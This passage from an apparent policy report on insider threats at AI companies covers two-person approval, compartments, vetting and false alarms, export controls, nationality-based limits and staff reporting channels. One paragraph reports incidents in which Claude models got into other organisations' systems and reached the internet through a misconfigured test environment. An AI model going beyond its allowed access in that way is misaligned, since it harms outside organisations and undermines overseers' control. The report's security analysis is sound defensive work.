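The zeros in the table assume that honest reviewers always refuse a bad request. Suppose instead that they are busy and approve one in ten. With two random reviewers and one corrupt person among the 20, the corrupt reviewer is in 10% of pairs, and the honest partner approves the request 10% of the time, which gives the attacker a 1% chance. In the other 90% of pairs, both reviewers are honest, and both approve the request 1% of the time. That adds 0.9%, for a total of about 2%.

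Requiring two reviewers is still a strong defence, but it depends on each reviewer deciding independently. If the second habitually approves whatever the first approved, the attacker's chance of success rises to 14.5%, the same as with one random reviewer, because only one person has examined the change.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and there is no good public estimate of how often reviewers at AI companies approve things they should refuse. But a reviewer checking the fortieth AI-written change of the day may well trust a colleague's earlier approval. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would prevent this with almost no extra work.

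A shared manager can defeat a two-person approval rule even when both reviewers are careful. Suppose 20 reviewers work in four teams of five, and one corrupt manager can pressure everyone on their team. Ten of the 190 possible pairs come entirely from that team, so if approvers are chosen at random, the attacker has a 1 in 19 chance of getting both from it. That is ten times the chance from bribing two ordinary reviewers. The company can fix this by requiring the two approvers to have different managers.

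That fix fails against a chief executive, because everyone ultimately reports to them. At SL4, RAND would give the security team "unreasonable" power to refuse, including a veto over product decisions. A veto does little good if the executive can fire whoever uses it, which is the same problem as at Boeing.

### Rotation, logged refusals and second looks

The 40% figure assumes that nobody notices the earlier refusals. If a refusal freezes the request until the security team reviews it, the accomplice gets one try and the chance falls back to 5%. If the freeze comes only after three refusals, the chance is about 14%. The log also needs to include withdrawn requests. Otherwise a requester who sees that the computer has picked a strict reviewer can cancel and resubmit until it picks a friendlier one. Most refused requests will be honest mistakes, so the log shouldn't count as evidence against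 anyone. The next reviewer just needs to know that an earlier one refused and why.

Rotation means people regularly hand over their duties to someone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend rotation and compulsory holidays for staff with high levels of access, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. Banks have long used compulsory leave for the same reason. Rotation also breaks up pairs of reviewers who have stopped checking each other, and an attacker who has spent a year cultivating a reviewer may find that the reviewer has moved on.

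Rotation lets more people see sensitive work, which conflicts with the SL3 caps meant to reduce that number. A company can partly avoid this conflict by rotating duties within a small, fixed group.

In a re-review, a different person checks past approvals. If the company rechecks a random 10% of them, a single bad approval has a 10% chance of being rechecked, but a reviewer who has made 20 bad approvals has an 88% chance of having at least one rechecked. This would help against repeated bribery like that at Amazon. It's almost useless against a single approval to copy the weights, because they will already have been taken by the time anyone looks.

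Tampering falls between the two. An attacker may need only one approved batch of poisoned data, but that data does little harm until the model goes into use. A company could therefore recheck every late change to the training data before release, while it can still retrain the model. After release, it might have to recall a model that customers already rely on.

### Dividing up what people know

Approval rules and output limits do little to protect an insight that fits on one page. The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information and access their work needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build it into their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which supplement the matching security levels (SLs) for weights. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales. It might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks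 thieves are more likely to target the weights.

They explain the levels through an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a recipe for training models with far less computing power than its competitors need. Dr Chen, on the data team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different data mixes.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker could get it by corrupting any one of those people. At ISL1, the company has better passwords and encryption, but any employee who logs in can still read the recipe. At ISL2, the head of the training team sends Chen a summary of what she needs instead of the recipe, but this practice relies only on custom and good judgement.

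ISL3 makes the division formal. The training team's work gets the codeword ALPINE and the data team's gets SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and the login system blocks anyone who isn't on that compartment's list. An ALPINE researcher writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. The transfer sets off an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. A recruited insider who tried to collect material from many compartments would leave a trail of such requests.

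At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the summary. Chen's copy carries a unique marker, so the company can trace it to her if it turns up elsewhere. Each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so even an administrator with full control of every SUMMIT server could not read ALPINE's files.

At ISL5 the two teams work in separate secure buildings, and Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who never see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone moving between them may have to wait through a cooling-off period.

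Each step reduces what one corrupt employee can give away. At ISL5, an intelligence service that wanted the secrets of five compartments would need to recruit someone in each. But compartments can't stop a corrupt researcher inside ALPINE from memorizing the ALPINE recipe and describing it to an outsider.

Compartmentalization is also weakest among executives, because they need to hear about everything. The recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room could have picked up conversations from many compartments. A rule about who may enter such a room also needs a lock to enforce it, since Alfozan allegedly went back in even after OpenAI had found the device.

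Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal one compartment's work to an employee in another. ISL4 bans assistants that send code to an outside company, but an assistant running on the developer's own servers can still leak code between compartments. Giving every team one assistant with access to everything undoes much of the separation between them, because an insider could get another team's work just by asking. The assistant therefore needs the same limits on access as the person using it.

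### What the companies say they do

Anthropic has published more detail about its controls than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When it introduced its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a two-person rule for access to model weights and limits on outbound data. It expected to lower those limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before someone noticed. RAND recommends these kinds of controls against insiders, yet Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders outside the standard's scope.

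Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security and reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block harmful actions by the company's own models. Both could also stop a person, if the reviewer is honest and paying attention. Three new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, took effect between late April and early July 2026, and the company publishes marked-up copies showing the changes. Outsiders can therefore follow the company's promises much more easily than its staff's actions.

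The summer's incidents, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems, are a reason not to rely on the promises alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to "a failure of operational security". In the three cases Anthropic reported in July, the models got onto the internet because a test environment at another company was misconfigured. No one has suggested that a corrupt insider was involved, but an insider could misconfigure a system on purpose, and the result would look the same.

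In its most detailed public account, from June 2024, OpenAI said that access to the storage for its research models' weights needed approval from more than one person, and that computers in its research environment could send data only to approved internet addresses. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had gone further, putting fingerprint checks on some rooms and keeping some of its technology on offline computers. The newspaper also described "tenting", which required staff working on the model later released as o1 to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. This is close to ISL3, at least for one project.

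For years, Google has described an internal check meant to stop its data centres from running unreviewed software, which it introduced partly to reduce the risk from insiders. The public descriptions concern software for Google's products and services, and it's unclear how far the check covers experiments at Google DeepMind.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the framework's recommended minimum for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't protect against a bribed employee. Google may well protect its models better than this.

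### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have verified very little of this. The companies hold ordinary security certificates, for which auditors check that a company follows its own stated procedures. These certificates don't establish that the procedures would stop a corrupt engineer with legitimate access.

The most promising step so far came in October 2026. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Anthropic also planned to have METR independently review the summer's incidents.

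At SL3, RAND recommends giving outside experts employee logins and having them try to steal the weights. METR now has something like those logins, but its task is to review safety, which can go well without anyone attempting a theft. No outside group appears to have published a test of whether one corrupt employee at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could copy the weights or get a harmful change approved.

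Such a test can be simple. The auditors the companies have promised to hire by 31 December could ask how many people can copy the weights and how often staff bypassed the second approval in the past year. They could also submit a harmless request that reviewers ought to refuse and see whether they do. A company could publish the results without telling an attacker much, provided it left out names and technical details.

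### How few people should have access?

The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

Giving fewer people access lowers the chance that at least one of them is corrupt. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one corrupt insider is 63% among 1,000 people, about 10% among 100 and 2% among 20.

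Cutting the number of people who can copy a model probably reduces the risk by less than the drop in headcount suggests. An intelligence service that knows only 20 people have this access will concentrate its money and threats on them, so each faces a higher risk than before. A smaller group also leaves fewer people to share the reviewing. If two randomly chosen reviewers must approve each request, and the pool shrinks from 20 reviewers to five, the chance that two corrupt reviewers can get a bad request through rises from 1 in 190 to 1 in 10.

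How much access limits hinder research depends on which permissions they cover. Most researchers don't need to read the weights if they have good tools for running and training the model. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease much of the conflict between security and research, and its SL3 benchmark sets low headcounts only for the most dangerous permissions. Letting only 20 people copy the weights seems well worth the inconvenience, but applying the same limit to experiments on the model would stop much of the company's research.

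Some of that research is about safety. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, doesn't meet SL3 because it gives users full access to the weights. Unless someone rewrites that software, researchers looking for hidden backdoors could be among the first to lose the access they need.

### How slow should the connection be?

RAND's experts disagreed just as strongly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, with little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely damage that work.

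A thief can get around a transfer limit by compressing the weights, taking only the most useful part, spreading the transfer over many accounts or carrying a drive out of the building. Most of these workarounds take time or need accomplices, and each gives the company another chance to notice. They are good reasons to set the limit low and combine it with other controls.

The complaint that the export limit hinders research is stronger for some projects than for others. Suppose an interpretability researcher records 10,000 numbers for each of a million tokens, at two bytes per number. The recording takes up 20 gigabytes, which would take 20 months to export at 1 gigabyte a month. If the researcher can analyse it on the protected server, only a few charts need to leave, and the limit hardly matters. If the analysis needs software that the server doesn't have, the project may stall.

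Output limits are harder still to apply to a public service. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting everything that leaves the weights' storage to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. A single server producing 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send out around 126 gigabytes of ordinary answers in a year, and a popular product needs many such servers. Larger models would make the limit easier to meet, and RAND says the right threshold needs more research. For now, strict output limits look practical for most research environments but not for a busy public service, where a narrow interface that returns only text is a more realistic protection.

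### What compartments cost

Compartments disrupt work more than either of these controls because they restrict conversation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the constraints become noticeable at ISL3, and at ISL4 and ISL5 they are likely to change how the whole organisation works. ISL4 includes travel rules, reviews of staff publications and searches when staff leave secure areas. ISL5 rules out remote work on sensitive insights and may require some staff to live on site.

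A ban on belonging to two compartments is especially awkward in AI research, because good ideas often come from combining fields. If Dr Chen could see the whole recipe, she might notice that a different mix of data would make half of it unnecessary, but she probably couldn't tell that from a summary. The company would never find out what it had missed, so this loss is almost impossible to measure.

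The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company. Several experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofed and shielded rooms, which most of those from intelligence agencies considered essential against a state.

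The decision to compartmentalize an insight should depend partly on how long the insight will stay useful. If competitors are likely to discover a technique within six months, a company gains little by slowing its own researchers for a year to protect it. The case for strict compartments is much stronger for a method that rivals are unlikely to find soon, or one that would help someone build a dangerous model cheaply. A company needs to start preparing before it makes such a discovery, because the secure buildings and staff clearances needed for ISL5 can take years to arrange.

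## Can vetting and monitoring find a recruited insider, and what do they cost?

Approval rules and output limits protect a company even when nobody knows who is corrupt. Vetting and monitoring are meant to identify the corrupt people. They catch careless insiders but are much worse at finding a few recruited people among thousands of honest ones, and most of the people they flag will have done nothing wrong.

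### What a background check finds

An ordinary commercial background check covers little more than criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities*. It can expose an invented job or a hidden fraud conviction, but it can't establish whether a candidate is deep in debt, in touch with a foreign intelligence service or easy to threaten. KnowBe4's check on a North Korean it hired as an engineer came back clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real American.

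A check at hiring also covers only the past. Linwei Ding joined Google about three years before his first secret upload, so even a thorough investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Ana Montes is a more troubling case, because Cuba had already recruited her when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she still passed the government's background investigation and later a polygraph.

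PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* cites a Financial Times report from June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had begun screening staff and candidates more closely. Strider Technologies, which supplies such checks, uses AI and collects data on foreign talent programmes and other recruiting methods, according to Asia Financial. This kind of search might find an undeclared post at a foreign university, which a criminal-records check would miss.

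Vetting can also misinterpret ordinary academic work. The Pentagon plans to use AI to vet the China ties of professors it funds. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that experts warn that software that misinterprets research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement.

### Declarations, travel and contacts

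Staff list their outside jobs, investments and directorships in a conflict-of-interest declaration. A dishonest employee will leave it blank, but the company can check declarations against public records. A search for Ding's name in Chinese might have turned up Zhisuan before Google heard about it. A false declaration is also grounds for dismissal, even if nobody can prove theft.

Since 2017, US rules have required people with security clearances to report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. A company can check travel reports against its own records. If a badge opens a door in California while its owner's account logs in from Beijing, there are few innocent explanations. This was the situation when Ding's colleague was scanning his badge for him.

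Contact reports are harder to use in AI research. Someone at a large conference may meet fifty foreign researchers in a week, and a form that lists all fifty is useless. Staff would file fewer and better reports if they only had to report people who press them about unpublished work, offer them money or ask them to keep the contact secret.

Executives need the same rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the affair compromised any company secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who warns that an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen by the time a security officer raises concerns,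 and who wants other people to have a way to intervene. A chief executive's contact reports should therefore go to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a committee of the board.

### Watching what people do

Activity monitoring means recording what staff open, copy, send and print, and looking for anything unusual. It works best against bulk copying. It's weak against someone who photographs a screen, as Coinbase's support agents allegedly did, and almost useless against someone who memorises a training method. A corrupt reviewer's approval also looks the same in the logs as an honest reviewer's.

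There is decent evidence that monitoring deters simple theft. After 392 American restaurants installed software to detect stealing by waiters, the theft it could identify fell by about 22% (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015). But unlike these waiters, a recruited insider may have help from an intelligence service, and nobody has published a comparable study of espionage.

### Tests of honesty

Some employers give candidates a questionnaire about their attitudes to theft and rule-breaking. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined the research on these questionnaires and found a correlation of 0.42 with self-reported misconduct, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in recorded misconduct. A recruiter could also coach a candidate on the answers.

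A company can instead use staged tests of behaviour, such as sending a reviewer a harmless request that breaks the rules or having someone pose as a headhunter and ask for confidential details. Rippling's fake Slack channel was a staged test of one suspect, and it worked well. Testing everyone has two drawbacks. A reviewer who approves the test request may be tired rather than corrupt, and staff who learn that a headhunter was really from the security team may hesitate to trust that team when a real recruiter threatens them.

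### Staff who are in trouble, and staff who are leaving

A company can also reduce the pressure on its staff by paying for debt advice, counselling or an immigration lawyer, and by promising that no one will lose their visa sponsorship for reporting a threat. These measures remove some of the leverage a recruiter would use and improve the employer's response to stress, which is the last step of the critical-path model, but they don't identify insiders.

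The best evidence that fair treatment reduces insider theft comes from factories. Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants and left it unchanged at a third. Theft rose at both plants with pay cuts, but it rose much less at the one where managers fully explained the cut and apologised for it. Three plants are a small sample, and stealing tools is very different from stealing model weights. Still, the experiment measured actual losses, which most research on insiders does not.

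Exit procedures are cheap and deserve more attention. The company collects devices, closes accounts, reminds the person what they may not take, and reviews their recent activity, though none of this can recover what the person remembers. Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme, which keeps a collection of insider cases, found that many people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. xAI's account of Xuechen Li fits that pattern but Ding's case does not, so the review needs to go back a year or two for anyone with high levels of access.

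### Fifty false alarms

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are recruited insiders. It buys a detector that catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff, which would be extraordinarily good. The detector flags four or five insiders and about 50 honest employees, so each person flagged has about a 1 in 12 chance of being an insider.

The detector rarely flags an honest person, but there are a thousand honest people for every insider, so its false alarms can still outnumber the insiders it catches. This is known as the base-rate problem.

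| Detector | Insiders flagged | Honest staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.5 | 5 | 33% |
| Two independent detectors, each 90% and 1%, both flag the person | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching more insiders. The third detector misses half the insiders, but its alerts are four times as likely to be correct as the first detector's.

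The first row covers a single round of checks. If the company ran checks every month and false alarms occurred at random, the detector would flag about 570 honest employees at least once within a year.

Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. Researchers often test detectors on simulated data from CERT, because companies rarely release real cases. One popular version has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 users. On that data, 87% of the first detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 8% at the company with five insiders in 5,000.

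Polygraphs have the same problem and are much less accurate. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A polygraph programme sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 honest people. If it were set to fail only about 40 honest people, eight of the ten spies would pass. US law also bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs.

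### What to do with an alert

When a flagged person is 11 times more likely to be innocent than guilty, an alert justifies only looking at more evidence. That evidence should be of a different kind. A researcher working nights before a deadline will log in at odd hours and move a lot of data, so detectors that measure those two things will both flag the same innocent person, and the 89% in the last row won't apply. Checking whether the person's project needed the files, or whether they have an undeclared business, would be more informative.

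In the meantime, the more a measure would hurt an honest employee, the stronger the evidence the company should have before taking it. A two-day pause on someone's permission to copy model weights does them almost no harm, so a weak alert can justify it. Suspending them or looking into their home life needs far stronger evidence. Few people should know who is under suspicion, and the employee's manager usually shouldn't be one of them. If an innocent explanation is still possible after the first checks, someone should ask the employee for it, unless the question would give a guilty person time to destroy evidence. The investigator should then test the answer, not simply accept it as Google's investigator did with Ding's.

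Montes's case is a good reason to keep records of alerts that led nowhere. In 1996 a colleague reported an uneasy feeling about her. An agency investigator, Scott Carmichael, interviewed her, found nothing and closed the matter. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and remembered her. But by the arithmetic above, most closed files will be about honest people, so the company should restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed time.

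Mishandled alerts also do damage. Trenchant dismissed a developer over a leak while the person actually stealing from the company was running the investigation. A wrongly accused employee may develop the kind of grievance that recruiters look for, and heavy monitoring can deter whistleblowers.

### What a programme costs

Ma, citing the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the salaries are $200,000 to $500,000, so the 71 hires in 2026 probably cost the three companies a total of $14 million to $36 million a year.

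That is little for companies whose model weights may be worth billions. Experienced investigators are the scarcer resource. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, said that demand for them exceeds supply. If each of the 570 false alarms took two days to resolve, they would occupy about five full-time investigators.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Thiel and colleagues (2022) gave about 200 American workers a task on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were being monitored. The monitored group cheated more, apparently because monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct. Monitoring could easily reduce the theft it can detect while weakening the honesty that a company relies on everywhere else, which would reconcile this result with the seemingly contradictory restaurant study. Protecting algorithmic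 insights depends heavily on that honesty.

### Clearances for AI researchers

*AI Security Priorities* proposes adapting the government's security clearances for AI companies. A clearance investigation looks at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, job history and social media. Applicants fill in long forms, give fingerprints and may take a polygraph. Lying on the forms can be a crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only being fired.

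The paper describes two ways the government could vet AI researchers in sensitive roles. It could grant them formal clearances, or it could run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. In both cases, people with more sensitive access would face deeper checks, and the company would repeat them periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

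Formal American clearances are generally open only to citizens, so foreign staff, who are a large part of the workforce at AI companies, could not get one. The selective version could cover all staff.

The paper's experts ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their top ten for importance. That seems about right. Re-vetting would address the biggest weakness of checks at hiring, and a financial review might have raised questions about the house Aldrich Ames bought with cash. But Ames, Hanssen and Montes all held clearances while they spied, and the paper gives no figures on how many spies the clearance process keeps out. It also cites Ding's conviction for stealing secrets for China's benefit, but a judge has since thrown out the espionage half of that verdict.

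According to the paper, overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented people. Employees may also avoid mental health treatment if they expect to be asked about it.

### The June letter to Anthropic

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to their country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Foreign persons include workers on H-1B visas but not permanent residents.

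On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under these rules, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order included the company's foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

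The government issued the order because it was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found, according to NDTV, and not because of an insider. Anthropic replied that the examples it had seen were minor and that other public models could do the same. Its foreign staff lost access because export law treats them like customers abroad, and nobody had accused them of anything.

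Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

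In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. It ended the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

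The settlement covered only those two models. Semafor argues in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that building frontier models might become illegal if the government applied the same rule to every developer, because so many foreigners work on them. The Information reported that officials had already considered barring foreign employees across the industry from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

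### Vetting without exclusion

A week before the first letter, President Trump had taken a different approach by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships could include "assisting with personnel vetting", but companies can decline that help and the agencies don't have to offer it.

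Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, the written procedures that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to decide which foreign staff may see what. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether they could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation.

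The plan has a model in American arms-export rules, some of which allow access based on a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone. But it can't avoid nationality altogether, because the same body of rules has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects that companies would have to keep them out of some weapons-related evaluations.

California law is another obstacle. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally tell that person what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that companies can't sensibly share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation.

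This would solve the company's legal problem, but it would make it harder for wrongly flagged employees to challenge the result. Many of the people such checks flag will be honest, and some will have been confused with someone who shares their name. They would learn of the mistake through their right to see the report. A cleared official outside the company could hear appeals instead, but the proposal doesn't include one.

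### Should nationality limit access?

Supporters of limits point first to pressure that an employee can't control, such as threats to parents living under an authoritarian government. A security analyst quoted by Asia Financial argued that merely having ties to certain countries can make someone exploitable, even if they wish the company no harm. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and blames talent programmes for getting engineers to pass on secrets (2025).

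Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire responded to Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest by repeating their view that the industry should focus on hiring citizens, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). In March a senior Pentagon official had cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as one of the department's concerns about the company.

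Excluding researchers with foreign ties would shut out much of the available talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. By another count, 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China is recruiting the same people. The United States has made this mistake before. It revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's clearance in 1950 and deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

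Blanket limits may also break the law. American employers generally can't discriminate by national origin, or by citizenship against most workers with permanent status, and export rules don't exempt them. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had made unlawful extra demands of non-citizens in its export checks.

US citizens also spy. Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who did, though we can't tell from it whether foreigners spy more often. Ahmad Abouammo, who took Saudi money while working at Twitter, was a US citizen. Peter Williams came from Australia, one of America's closest allies.

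Nationality would be a very poor way to detect insiders, even if foreign staff were a much higher risk. Suppose half of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, and four of the five insiders are among them. Barring all 2,500 would exclude 2,496 honest people to stop four insiders, and would miss the fifth. Only 1 in 625 of the people barred would be an insider, compared with 1 in 12 of the people flagged by the imaginary detector.

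The argument about relatives is stronger for the few people who can copy the weights, because each of them could do so much harm. But a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai faces the same pressure as a colleague on a visa, and a Chinese national whose whole family lives in California may face less. A company that wants to assess this risk should ask everyone with that access where their close family lives, and offer help to those who could be pressured through their relatives.

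### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a programme organised around one country. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. It had some successes. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, had invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China and then asked for technical data. The company and the engineer worked with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

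In many other cases, professors faced charges over undisclosed Chinese funding or posts but were not accused of passing on secrets. Charles Lieber was convicted, but a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants by late 2021. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the main economic espionage law. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some were in China, where American courts could not reach them. Nearly 90% of those charged were of Chinese heritage.

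The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of the programme.

Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, mostly before or just after the programme ended. About 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried academics may have been the most likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. For an AI company, that fear is a security problem as well as a hiring problem, because an engineer who thinks that any mention of family in China will end their career has a strong reason to keep quiet when someone threatens that family.

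## Where can staff report an approach, a threat or pressure to approve?

An employee of an AI company may need to report that a stranger has offered them money, that someone is threatening them, or that their managers want them to approve something unsafe. These reports should go to different people, and the employee needs different protection in each case. Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, so they can help a reviewer whose managers are pressing for approval, but they do very little for an employee whom a recruiter has already compromised.

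### "Someone tried to recruit me"

Staff should report an approach to the company's security team, which can check whether the same person has contacted anyone else. One odd message from a consultancy may mean nothing, but the same message to five employees is probably part of a campaign. Staff can also report directly to the FBI, which takes tips online and at its field offices. In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority's Think Before You Link campaign explains how to recognise and report fake profiles on networking sites.

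An employee who is approached has done nothing wrong, so they mainly need to know that reporting won't harm them. People keep quiet because they feel foolish, aren't sure the approach was real or have already answered a few questions. Foreign staff have more to fear. An engineer from China who reports a Chinese headhunter may expect the security team to suspect them because of their nationality, even though they made the report. A company can promise in writing that no one will lose access, a promotion or visa sponsorship just for making a report. It also helps to ask staff about approaches early and often, because someone who reports an offer before taking any money, as the Tesla employee did, has no wrongdoing to admit.

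The published policies barely mention this situation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report misconduct to a team called Global Security Investigations, but it describes misconduct by OpenAI's own personnel and by companies it works with, such as suppliers, which doesn't include an approach from a stranger on LinkedIn. OpenAI may well have separate instructions for such approaches, but an employee who read only this policy would have to guess where to report one.

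### "Someone is threatening me, or I have already given them something"

Hanna, the fictional researcher from the expert-call example, has taken $2,400, written a note and sent an organisation chart. The caller now wants her to approve an access request. If she tells her employer, she also has to admit what she has already done. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, disclosing confidential information to outsiders without permission is misconduct. Whistleblower laws won't protect her job, because they cover reports of an employer's wrongdoing or of public danger, and she would be reporting her own mistake and a stranger's threat.

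Hanna should first talk to her own lawyer, unless someone is in immediate danger, in which case she should call the police. The company's lawyers and investigators act for the company, which may pass on what she tells them. Linwei Ding's signed statement to Google ended up in his indictment. Only prosecutors, not the company, can promise her immunity. Her lawyer can ask the FBI about terms before she says anything that could incriminate her. The lawyer may also tell her that a general note and an organisation chart don't amount to a crime, which she probably doesn't know.

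The company can still promise not to dismiss people who come forward early, before giving away much, and tell the whole story. It can pay for an independent lawyer, and keep paying the employee's salary and sponsoring their visa while it investigates. It can quietly remove Hanna's power to approve requests, so that the caller has nothing to gain from her. Removing that power matters most when the threat is against relatives abroad. Neither the company nor the FBI can do much for parents who live under the government making the threat, but an employee who truly can't do what that government wants is less useful to it.

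Aviation has a working version of this bargain, though it excludes crimes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which disciplines pilots. If the FAA learns of a mistake some other way, it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

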